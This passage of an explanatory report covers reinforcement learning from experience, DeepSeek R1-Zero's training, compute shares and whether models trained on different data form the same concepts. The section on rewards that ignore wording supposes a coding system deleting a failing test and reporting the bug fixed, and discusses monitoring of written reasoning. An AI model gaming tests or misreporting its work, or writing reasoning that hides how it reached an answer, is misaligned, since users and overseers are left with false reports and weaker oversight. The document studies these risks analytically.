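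Silver and Sutton give little evidence for this wider claim. The two successes they cite, AlphaProof and work by the Chinese company DeepSeek, both come from mathematics, where a program can check an answer quickly and with certainty. A health assistant would wait months to find out whether its advice had worked, and the result would also depend on everything else in the user's life. They suggest a network that combines measurements according to the user's goal and adjusts to the user's feedback, but they report no test of it. They also accept that learning from the physical world takes real time. Their argument is strongest for digital environments, where attempts are fast and cheap.

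### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek built R1-Zero to find out how far reinforcement learning could go without worked examples from people. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model that had been through pretraining and nothing else. Training then repeated four steps:

1. A fixed prompt tells the model to write out its reasoning between two markers and then give its answer.
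2. The model writes several attempts at the same problem.
3. A program rewards each attempt for a correct final answer and for following the format. Nothing judges the reasoning itself.
4. The training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem. It makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in the last step is:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

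Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right, earning 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the network's parameters in proportion to these advantages. If all eight attempts are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

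*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives R1-Zero's scores, before and after training, on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the scores of two related models.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Score on AIME 2024, one attempt per problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | None | 15.6% |
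| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary tuning as an assistant | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning and worked examples | 79.8% |

Taking R1-Zero's most common answer from many attempts raised its score to 86.7%. The gain from 15.6% is striking, but it looks larger than it is because the base model had never learned to answer questions. Ordinary tuning alone had brought V3 to 39.2%.

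R1-Zero's answers also grew longer during training, and the model began to reconsider its earlier steps, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies a bias in DeepSeek's algorithm that may also lengthen incorrect answers, so the added length is weaker evidence of careful thought than it seems.

R1-Zero was trained without human demonstrations of reasoning, but it still depended on human text. Its base model, V3, had been pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the problems and their correct answers came from outside the system. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that even reconsideration in the model's reasoning often begins with "wait" or "alternatively", which people write when they change their minds. The amount of reinforcement learning can be very small if the pretraining suits the task. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports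 results from 27 hours of reinforcement learning on eight chips, starting with a small model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics.

### Whether text is the wrong place to start

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* calls today's technology a good enough foundation and doesn't ask developers to abandon text. AlphaProof began with human proofs. Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that a model trained to predict text has no goal and gets no feedback from the world on whether it was right. He said that adding experience to such a model therefore means starting in the wrong place. He has since co-founded Oak Lab, which wants to build agents that learn from their own experience "rather than from us", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

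The essay gives one reason to distrust text. A system that learned to reason from human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 1,000 years ago might have explained them by God. People replaced those explanations by running experiments. This is a good argument for letting a system test what it has read, but it doesn't show that reading does harm. The people who overturned the old theories had learned them first, and the text available now includes the results of their experiments.

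Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI, replied to Sutton that animals get a head start from evolution. A zebra, for example, can run soon after birth. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they give models a similar head start by pretraining them on text, which Karpathy called "our crappy evolution". The head start from evolution also weakens LeCun's comparison with a child.

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning depended on starting from a pretrained model, V3-Base. A network with random parameters that picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of writing five particular tokens in a row. At a billion attempts a second, it would take about 300 million years on average to succeed once, and until then every attempt would earn the same reward. V3-Base already solved AIME problems about one time in six, so the algorithm had successes to reinforce from the start.

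Besides text, self-play offers a way around this problem. When two copies of a program play Go at random, one still wins, so AlphaZero could learn from its first games without any human examples. Other environments where agents compete could supply the same kind of early signal. But Go has complete rules and an undisputed winner, and nobody has built an equivalent for writing a contract or diagnosing an illness.

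### What Silver's company has shown

Silver left DeepMind to pursue this approach. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. The company's plan is stricter than the approach in the 2025 essay. Huang and Lin of Sequoia, which co-led the investment, summarise the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation."

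Ineffable Intelligence had published no paper, benchmark or demonstration by November 2026, according to FutureSearch's *In which domain will Ineffable Intelligence's first headline public result be* (2026). FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, says that David Silver and his colleague Lasse Espeholt plan to train agents in "crucibles", large simulated worlds with millions of interacting inhabitants. Silver has predicted extremely strong evidence for the approach by about October 2027, but FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* puts the median date for any public result at February 2028.

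The company's year of silence means little, because its computing cluster only came online in June 2026. But there is still no public evidence, outside games and similar closed problems, for the stronger claim that a general system can do without human text. Silver also seems to have no immediate plan to compete with language models. FutureSearch quotes him as saying that generative language, video and code "are in good hands".

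### New data that is still text

The same record can be both interaction data and text, because "interaction data" describes where data comes from and "text" describes its form. Suppose a system has to fix a faulty program. It reads the bug report, runs the tests, reads the error message, changes a few lines and runs the tests again. This produces a new record, most of which no person wrote, but nearly all of it is in English or code, both of which people designed. The same is true when a system works on formal proofs.

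A system could therefore learn mostly from interaction data and have no more contact with the physical world than a text model does. LeCun's complaint that AI systems lack such contact would still apply.

When a system learns to use a computer through the screen, as people do, images can make up most of the tokens in its training record. If each step adds a screenshot of 280 tokens, which is Google's high-resolution setting for a video frame, and the system writes 100 tokens of reasoning and commands, images account for 74% of the total. Those images mostly show menus, forms and documents that people made. This kind of training normally uses the reward to adjust the probabilities of only the tokens that the system wrote. As with the images in *Apertus 1.5*, the screenshots count toward the token total, but the system isn't trained to predict them.

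Generating large amounts of interaction data isn't hard. If each session runs to 100,000 tokens, 150 million sessions would match the 15 trillion tokens of text that Meta used for Llama 3. Creating enough varied tasks and reliable ways to check them is harder, and people still do much of that work. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which supplies training data to DeepMind, Meta and Apple, has moved from selling human examples to working mostly on reinforcement learning.

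Some developers want AI systems to choose what they practise. International Business Times UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) describes a model from the start-up Induction Labs that learned from experience it had discovered for itself. Induction Labs reports that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of computer terminal use that the company had kept out of training. People still built the environments and the programs that check results.

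Silver and Sutton acknowledge in a footnote that experience and human data aren't opposites. They give the example of a dog, which learns entirely from experience, though much of that experience involves people.

### How much training compute goes to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token than pretraining, because the system has to write each attempt before it can learn from it. By the usual rule of thumb, training on a token takes about 6 operations per parameter, and writing one takes about 2. If a developer trained a model on equal numbers of text tokens and tokens from its own attempts, then:

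reinforcement learning's share of operations = (6 + 2) ÷ (6 + 6 + 2) = 57%

Reinforcement learning's share of the cost would be higher still, because chips are idle more often during reinforcement learning than during pretraining. To convert operations into dollars, Epoch AI assumes that pretraining uses 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning 5 to 20%. At the midpoints of these ranges, reinforcement learning would account for 73% of the cost of the same training, and the full ranges give 50 to 90%. An estimate that half of a model's training went to reinforcement learning could therefore mean quite different things, depending on whether it measures operations or cost.

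Few developers publish enough to determine what share of training compute goes to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's figures are the best documented. It reported about 147,000 chip-hours for R1, including R1-Zero, and about 2.8 million for V3, the model R1 was built on, so reinforcement learning and related steps took about 5% of the total. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining.

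Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, disclosed spending more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than on pretraining the base model. Digital Applied, a marketing-minded consultancy blog, also claims that frontier labs in general now do the same. It cites DeepSeek-R1 as a sign of the shift, although R1's own figures suggest that more compute went to pretraining.

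| System | Share of training compute spent on reinforcement learning | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 5% | Chip-hours that DeepSeek reported |
| Grok 4 | About half | A chart from xAI's launch |
| Composer 1.5 | More than half | Cursor's statement, as Digital Applied reports it |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 5 | Not published | |

Less direct evidence also suggests a rise in reinforcement learning. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that later gains have come largely from more reinforcement learning. If they are right, this training accounts for much of what those systems can do, whatever its share of compute. But both analysts work for a firm that had already publicly backed this thesis, and they are describing another company's unpublished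 choices.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin. It also says developers have probably made this training considerably more efficient since o1 and o3, so reinforcement learning's share of compute could stop growing even as its effect on the system increases.

Pretraining also still matters. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published how well its models predict text after pretraining and how this has improved over time. OpenAI proposed the measure as a way to pace AI development, which would make little sense if pretraining no longer mattered.

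A reasonable estimate is that reinforcement learning's share rose from a few percent in early 2025 to around half at some developers by 2026. Only the low end of that range is based on detailed figures. For frontier systems in late 2026, the share could be well above or below half.

### When the reward ignores the wording

A model's reasoning can become hard to read when training rewards only results, as R1-Zero's often did. The model also mixed several languages in a single response. Its reward depended on the final answer and the format, so switching between English and Chinese did not lower it. Pretraining had taught the model to write as people do, but the later training did not reward it for doing so.

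According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), DeepSeek corrected this in R1 by training the model on worked examples before the reinforcement learning and adding a reward for keeping to one language. R1 also scored higher than R1-Zero, so readable reasoning didn't obviously reduce its ability. The comparison isn't conclusive, though, because R1 also had more training of other kinds.

Some people would rather let the language of a model's reasoning drift. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) asks whether a model might perform better if it could think in any language, including code, and have the result translated for the user. Silver and Sutton think human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for thought. They expect self-taught systems to find more efficient ones, perhaps using continuous numbers instead of words, and acknowledge that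 this may make the systems harder to interpret.

A change of wording isn't necessarily a change of concepts. A mathematician who switches from English to Chinese halfway through a proof still means the same thing by "prime number", and R1-Zero's mixed languages are no evidence that its concepts changed. The more worrying drift, in what words mean, could happen in plain English. Suppose a coding system is rewarded when a program passes its tests. People call a bug "fixed" when the program works, and they use tests as a sign of that. The system may come to treat "fixed" as meaning that the tests pass, even if it got them to pass by deleting the one that failed. Its report that the bug is fixed would then be easy to read but false in the sense that matters to the user. This is the vault problem of Christiano and colleagues in a digital setting, with the test results in place of the camera.

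A reward based on measured results doesn't have to pull a system away from human concepts. To write software that a customer will accept, a system has to understand fairly well what the customer wants, so the reward would push it toward the customer's concepts, as predicting text does. The risk of moving away from human concepts is greatest where the check poorly measures what people mean, or where it accepts any route to the answer, as a proof checker does.

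In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. The report is credible because a developer has little to gain from admitting this about its flagship product, but it doesn't establish that reinforcement learning was the cause. A more capable model may also need to write down less because it can do more of its reasoning inside the network.

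There is also evidence that reasoning has stayed mostly readable. R1's reasoning was clear enough for *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* to identify where the model reconsidered. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a broader study by OpenAI researchers published in December 2025, tested whether a monitor could predict things about a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. It found that most frontier models were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so, and that longer reasoning generally made it easier. Reinforcement learning at the scale developers had then reached did not make monitoring much harder.

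The study came out before Astra, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's later report. It suggests that a system can go through a lot of reinforcement learning and still reason in recognisable language. It is less reassuring about systems trained with far more reinforcement learning.

Developers could respond by rewarding clear reasoning directly, as DeepSeek did when it rewarded the use of one language. That is fairly safe for a surface feature such as language. But if they rewarded reasoning that looks sensible, the system could learn to write a sensible account while reaching its answer some other way. The text would then be easier to read but less useful for finding out what the system knows.

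## Do models trained on different data form the same concepts?

A shift toward training on video, sensor logs or a system's own experience would change the system's concepts only if those concepts depend on the training data. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks converge on the same internal picture of the world as they grow and take on more tasks, whether they learn from text, images or other data. If they are right, the training mix affects how quickly and cheaply a system learns but has little effect on the concepts it ends up with.

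The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. On this view, text and photographs are different shadows of the same objects, and a good enough learner can work out the objects from either.

### Why models might converge

Researchers can compare two networks' representations by checking which inputs each network treats as similar. They can't compare the representations number by number, because the tenth number in one doesn't correspond to the tenth number in the other. If a network trained on photographs and a network trained on captions both place horses closer to donkeys than to teapots, their representations match in that respect. Representational alignment is the extent to which they match across many inputs.

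Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect alignment to grow. First, fewer representations work as the number of tasks increases. A network that only has to tell day from night can rely on brightness, but far fewer representations will do if it also has to recognise animals, read signs and judge distances, so two networks that succeed are more likely to have similar ones. Second, a larger network can express more functions, so it is more likely to get close to the best representation, if there is one. Third, networks tend to find simple solutions, and larger networks seem to do so more strongly, so if many representations fit the data, large networks should settle on the same simple ones.

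They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world. Suppose that a network learns by judging which observations tend to occur close together in time. For observations a and b, the best similarity it can assign is, up to a constant:

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a and b together) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose that beaches, the sea and offices each appear in 10% of observations. If a beach and the sea appear together in 5%, their similarity is log(0.05 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1)) = 1.6. If a beach and an office appear together in 0.1%, it is log(0.001 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1)) = −2.3. Suppose also that every event produces one picture and one sentence, and that different events never produce the same picture or sentence. Pictures of beaches then occur with pictures of the sea as often as the matching sentences occur together, so a network trained only on pictures and one trained only on sentences learn the same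 similarities.

The one-to-one assumption doesn't hold for real data. Many different photographs fit the caption "a dog on a beach", and, as a reviewer pointed out to Huh and colleagues, no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They accept that two models can't converge fully if their data contain different information, and suggest that the information the data share limits how closely the models can agree.

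The theory works well for colour. Huh and colleagues compared how similar 20 colours look to people, how similar the colour words are to a language model, and how often the colours appear near each other in small photographs. All three produced roughly the same arrangement of colours. But colour is an easy case, because people have common words for it and every colour photograph shows it.

The hypothesis also implies that training on one kind of data should help a model with another. Huh and colleagues expect that pixels can substitute for words as training data at some ratio, so adding images would improve even a language model. The blank-padding tests of Wu and colleagues gave that prediction little support, at least for ordinary text and small models.

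### The mutual nearest-neighbour score

To measure alignment, Huh and colleagues used a collection of images with captions. They gave the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each item, they listed the k items closest to it in each model's representation, and counted how many appeared on both lists:

score for an item = number of shared neighbours ÷ k

The overall score is the average across items. The table shows the calculation for five invented items with k = 2. In this example, the image model gives more weight to the setting and the text model gives more weight to the animal.

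| Item | Image model's two closest | Text model's two closest | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horse on a beach | Dog on a beach, boat on a beach | Dog on a beach, horse in a stable | 0.5 |
| Dog on a beach | Horse on a beach, boat on a beach | Horse on a beach, dog in a basket | 0.5 |
| Boat on a beach | Horse on a beach, dog on a beach | Horse on a beach, dog on a beach | 1 |
| Horse in a stable | Dog in a basket, horse on a beach | Horse on a beach, dog in a basket | 1 |
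| Dog in a basket | Horse in a stable, dog on a beach | Dog on a beach, horse in a stable | 1 |

For the horse on the beach, the lists share only the dog on the beach, so the score is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. The average across all five items is 0.8, which is less impressive than it sounds because each item has only four possible neighbours, and two models that chose at random would average 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The text model lists both beach animals as the boat's closest neighbours only because there is no other boat.

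The real test used 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions and compared each item's ten nearest neighbours (k = 10). Chance would give a score of about 0.01 (10 ÷ 1,023). The best pair of models scored 0.16, so they shared between one and two of each item's ten neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues took the highest score across all pairs of layers because they didn't know where in the networks agreement would appear. The language models that predicted text best agreed most with the vision models, which is the trend behind the hypothesis. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones also resembled one another more.

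Huh and colleagues leave open whether a score of 0.16, out of a maximum of 1, shows strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with most of the difference unexplained.

### From a thousand items to 15 million

In April 2026, Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with the same 1,024 pairs as queries, but drew the possible neighbours from up to 15 million images and captions. With ten neighbours per query, the score for one typical pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which means the two models shared about one neighbour for every twelve queries.

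When a model has 1,024 captions to choose from, the nearest one is often not very close to the query. Its average similarity was 0.50, where 1 means identical, and this rose to 0.76 with a million captions. But the matches that different models find in the larger collection are seldom the same item, as with the picture of a car described earlier.

A score of 0.008 is far above chance, because two random lists of ten drawn from 15 million items would almost never overlap. But identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so Koepke and colleagues say that beating chance by a large factor shows only partial, coarse agreement. The measure also still works on the larger collection, because scores for pairs of language models and pairs of vision models fell much less in the same test.

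The models still agreed on broad categories in larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, the score stayed about the same as the collection grew. The original test used ten neighbours out of 1,024 items, which is also about 1%, so it had measured only this coarse agreement.

They then used ImageNet's named categories to examine finer detail, ranking every pair of images from most to least alike according to each model and comparing the rankings. Agreement between vision and language models reached only 51 to 58% of the agreement between vision models. Longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words, so even 500-word captions didn't close the gap. The language models agreed closely with one another about which members of a category were most alike, and so did the vision models. The gap therefore isn't just noise, because each kind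 of model arranges the details in its own consistent way.

The same test gave the same pattern on 100,000 video clips and 100,000 sound recordings as it did on photographs. This is the evidence most relevant to a shift toward video, although it covers only one video model and one audio model. Koepke and colleagues also checked 55 language models. Among the newer ones, models that scored higher on reasoning tests were no longer more similar to vision models.

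### Correcting for model size

Measured similarity between models can also rise with their size for purely statistical reasons, even if their representations aren't converging. Representations with thousands of numbers have many chances to match by accident when researchers compare them on only a thousand items. Taking the best score across all pairs of layers inflates the result further. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs of layers, and the highest of 768 noisy scores will usually be well above the average.

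Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which applies it to several measures, describes how it works:

1. Shuffle the pairs at random, so that each image goes with the wrong caption.
2. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, just as in the real test.
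3. Repeat this many times to see what scores chance produces.
4. Set a threshold that only a small fraction of the shuffled scores exceed.
5. Treat any real score at or below the threshold as zero, and rescale the rest so that the maximum is still 1.

After this correction, most of the evidence of convergence disappeared from measures that compare the whole arrangement of items, but models still showed agreement about which items are near neighbours. Gröger and colleagues call their view Aristotelian because models seem to share local relationships but not one overall picture of reality.

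The shuffling correction tests whether the agreement is real, and the larger collection tests how detailed it is. Koepke and colleagues point out that the neighbourhoods that survived the correction also covered about 1% of the items. The two studies are therefore fairly consistent, since both find a real overlap limited to broad categories.

### Clean captions and newer models

In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, a reply published in November 2026, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues defend part of the original trend. They suspected that poor captions were hiding it. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a vision model trained on images without captions, and checked whether language models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, agreed more with DINOv3. The table gives the correlation for each set of captions, where 1 is a perfect relationship and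 0 is none.

| Captions | Correlation between MMLU score and alignment |
| --- | --- |
| CC3M, short and written by a model | 0.26 |
| Wikipedia, short and noisy | 0.46 |
| DOCCI, shortened to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |
| DOCCI, long and carefully written by people | 0.66 |

The relationship was clear with the DOCCI captions, even after a model had shortened them, so the quality of the captions seems to matter more than their length. Correcting the scores for chance did not change the DOCCI result. But with only 21 language models, all four figures are compatible with a true correlation of 0.6, so some of the apparent effect of cleaner captions could be luck.

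Language models that did better on a science test matched the vision model more closely, but those that did better on arithmetic problems did not. Herbst and colleagues suggest this is because facts about the world appear in both text and images, while calculation has little to do with what things look like.

On the better captions, a vision model and a language model shared about three neighbours in ten, while two models of the same kind shared about five. Separately trained models even scored higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2, which were trained on captions, but a newer model that had also learned from images paired with text scored higher still. Most of the agreement came from about 100 of the 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions in the language models' representations.

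Each test used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so it again measured agreement about the closest 1% of items. The result therefore doesn't contradict the drop that Koepke and colleagues found, but it is good evidence that coarse agreement still increases as language models learn more about the world.

### Moving a word from one model to another

Two models can represent the same items as similar but use those representations differently. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (November 2026), Murphy and Brostow tested more directly whether models use their representations in the same way. For each word, they found the direction in a model's internal activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then tried to move these directions between models.

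The method assumes that two models arrange their words in the same shape but use different axes. Suppose that in model A the direction for "dog" is at 10 degrees, "puppy" at 25 and "carburettor" at 100. In model B, "dog" is at 70 degrees and "carburettor" at 160. Rotating A's directions by 60 degrees matches both words, so "puppy" should be at 85 degrees in B, although nobody used "puppy" to find the rotation. Real models have thousands of dimensions, but the procedure is the same. Murphy and Brostow calculated the rotation from some words and tested it on others.

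In one test, researchers took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in Llama 3.1, a language model trained only on text. They rotated this difference and added it to the activity of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, while that model processed a photograph of a dog. Qwen3-VL then reported an elephant. When they added the difference to only one half of a picture with two dogs, the answer changed for only that half in 92% of tests.

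Qwen3-VL was trained on images paired with text, which could explain the match, so Murphy and Brostow also tested 19 image classifiers trained without text. The table compares each transferred direction with the receiving model's own direction for the same thing. The last two rows give the increase in the model's score for the right category or word, on a logarithmic scale.

| Model that received the direction | Effect of transferred direction | Effect of model's own direction | Transferred effect as a share |
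| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL, answers that name the new object | 87% | 99% | 88% |
| SDXL, an image generator, pictures that show the new object | 55% | 89% | 62% |
| Image classifiers, direction from a language model | 3.10 | 13.5 | 23% |
| Language models, direction from an image classifier | 3.11 | 15.7 | 20% |

An increase of 3.10 multiplies the odds of the chosen category by about 20. The transfer worked in both directions for all 437 pairs of models, but about two thirds of the increase also went to closely related categories. The rotation therefore transferred the general kind of object better than the specific one, which agrees with the nearest-neighbour evidence.

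The classifiers had never seen text, but they were still exposed to human concepts, because people chose the 1,000 ImageNet categories they learned to reproduce. Murphy and Brostow also tested vision models that had learned from images without categories, adding a simple classifier to their output afterwards. These models' directions didn't match those of language models, and a partly untrained network's directions matched better. Murphy and Brostow conclude that a model seems to need training toward some meaningful output, such as words or categories, before its directions line up with a language model's.

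The vision models trained without category labels are the most relevant to a shift toward video or sensor data, because a JEPA also learns without labels. These models did agree with language models about broad groups of images in tests by Herbst and colleagues. A model trained mainly on video might therefore group things much as people do, but people might have no easy way to find or change a particular concept inside it.

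Neither November study tested a model trained only on sensor data. The vision models learned from photographs, and the comparisons relied on captions, words or category names. Running the same comparisons on laser scans or joint angles would require written descriptions of the recordings, which would contain only what people noticed and could put into words. Huh and colleagues said they hadn't yet seen the same convergence in robotics. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls the extension to models that predict the results of actions "largely unexplored".

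### Agreement without understanding

Even strong similarity between models' representations may not show that the models share any understanding. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models' representations on 800 reasoning problems, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. The representations were more alike on problems that most of the models failed (0.90) than on problems that most of them solved (0.83), except in mathematics, where they were more alike on the easier problems. Pairs of untrained networks scored 0.86 on the same measure and pairs of trained ones scored 0.61, so much of the similarity must come from the way these networks are built.

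Usama and Chang also found that a simple classifier trained on one model's activity to predict whether its answer was correct could do the same for another model with 66% accuracy, only slightly better than the 63% it would get by always choosing the more common outcome. Removing this information from a model changed 1.5 to 5.5% of its answers, so the model barely used it. Murphy and Brostow's directions did change what models produced, but their test concerned which object or word a model names, which is simpler than whether its reasoning is right.

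*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) goes further, arguing on philosophical grounds that alignment can't establish what a representation is about. A brain state that occurs whenever someone sees a dog may also occur when they see a horse in poor light, so it's unclear whether the state represents dogs or dogs and badly lit horses. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Even if two models represented exactly the same scenes as alike, that wouldn't settle what their representations are about. In the vault that Christiano and colleagues describe, "the diamond is there" and "the camera shows a diamond" are either both true or both false in all ordinary footage, so agreement on that footage can't distinguish the two concepts.

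Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the system uses a representation and whether it leads to success or failure. For the vault, this would mean checking whether the system relies on the state when it predicts what happens to the diamond, or only when it predicts what the camera will show.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Training a model on measurements alone avoids the human categories that come with most images. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the movements of planets, where people know exactly which concepts explain the data.

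The training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. It consisted of about 20 billion tokens giving the positions of these bodies at regular intervals of a week or six months, with no words and no information about force or mass. The model, which had 109 million parameters, learned to predict the next position. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error.

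The astronomer Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, from the observation that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on two masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r between them:

F ∝ m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model had learned something like Newton's law of gravity or could only predict orbits, as Kepler could. If it used such a law internally, it should learn to calculate forces from a few examples. They trained it on the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, but it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly.

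They then trained it on forces from thousands of other systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. They repeated the search on five random samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of which contained both masses and the distance. One was:

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

This formula implies that a star would pull on a planet just as hard at any distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from every sample, so the task was possible.

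The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so a planet's path didn't depend on its own mass, and no model could have worked out that mass from the path. To address this possible objection, Vafa and colleagues included two force measurements from each test system in the training data. They also ran a second experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose movements do reveal both masses. The best formula in that experiment was F ∝ m₁ ÷ eʳ, which is also wrong.

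Vafa and colleagues found a similar result with models trained on moves from the board game Othello. The models nearly always predicted legal moves. When they trained one model further to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal next moves right. It had learned little about the board beyond what it needed to predict the next move.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) accepts the orbit result and tries to explain it. Its full title attributes what such models learn to their inductive biases, the kinds of solution a network tends toward when the data allow several. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work that supports this, in which other researchers recovered the law of gravity from orbital data using a different kind of network with Newton's laws of motion built in. The missing concept was therefore available in the data, but the kind of network and training behind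 the orbit result did not produce it.

Supporters of the Platonic hypothesis can reply that the experiment isn't a counterexample, because Huh and colleagues expect convergence only in systems that do many tasks well. They warn that a system with one narrow task may find a shortcut, and predicting orbits requires only Kepler's ellipses. A model that also had to predict tides, rockets and falling apples would gain more from learning one law that covers them all. This is a reasonable reply, but nobody has shown that such a model would learn that law, and the experiment is still a warning about specialist systems trained on sensor data. For example, a company could train a model to predict a jet engine's readings very accurately without the model forming the concept of a cracked blade.

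### Three senses of "alien"

The earlier discussion of the vault separated three ways in which a model's concepts might be alien. The evidence above supports them unequally.

None of this evidence points to concepts with no human counterpart, but the tests weren't designed to find them. A neighbour score measures only what two models share, so a low score could mean either an unfamiliar concept or a poor one. The strange force formulas changed from one sample to the next, which suggests a patchwork of rules rather than an unfamiliar physics. If so, the model lacks a concept of force, and even an honest reporter asked about the force on a planet would have nothing stable to translate. Missing concepts may be a more practical problem than unfamiliar ones for models trained on sensor data.

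The evidence best supports the view that models trained on different data form familiar concepts but arrange them differently. Models trained on images and models trained on text agree fairly well about broad categories but differ on which members of a category belong together. Either kind of model could probably give a reliable answer about whether a picture shows a dog. Answers that depend on finer distinctions, such as whether the dog is about to bite, are less reliable. Longer descriptions may not help much, since the agreement between models that Koepke and colleagues measured stopped improving after a couple of hundred words.

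The Othello models represented the game more coarsely than people do because they only had to predict legal moves, which complicates the idea that sensor data would lead to finer-grained concepts. The level of detail seems to depend on what the model has to predict. A model that has to predict camera frames might track position and movement closely but not represent at all who owns an object or whether someone agreed to be filmed. V-JEPA's expectation that objects persist fits this pattern, because a hidden object often reappears and changes the later frames.

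People film and select most video, so a model trained on it would probably miss fewer of the distinctions people care about than one trained on engine readings.
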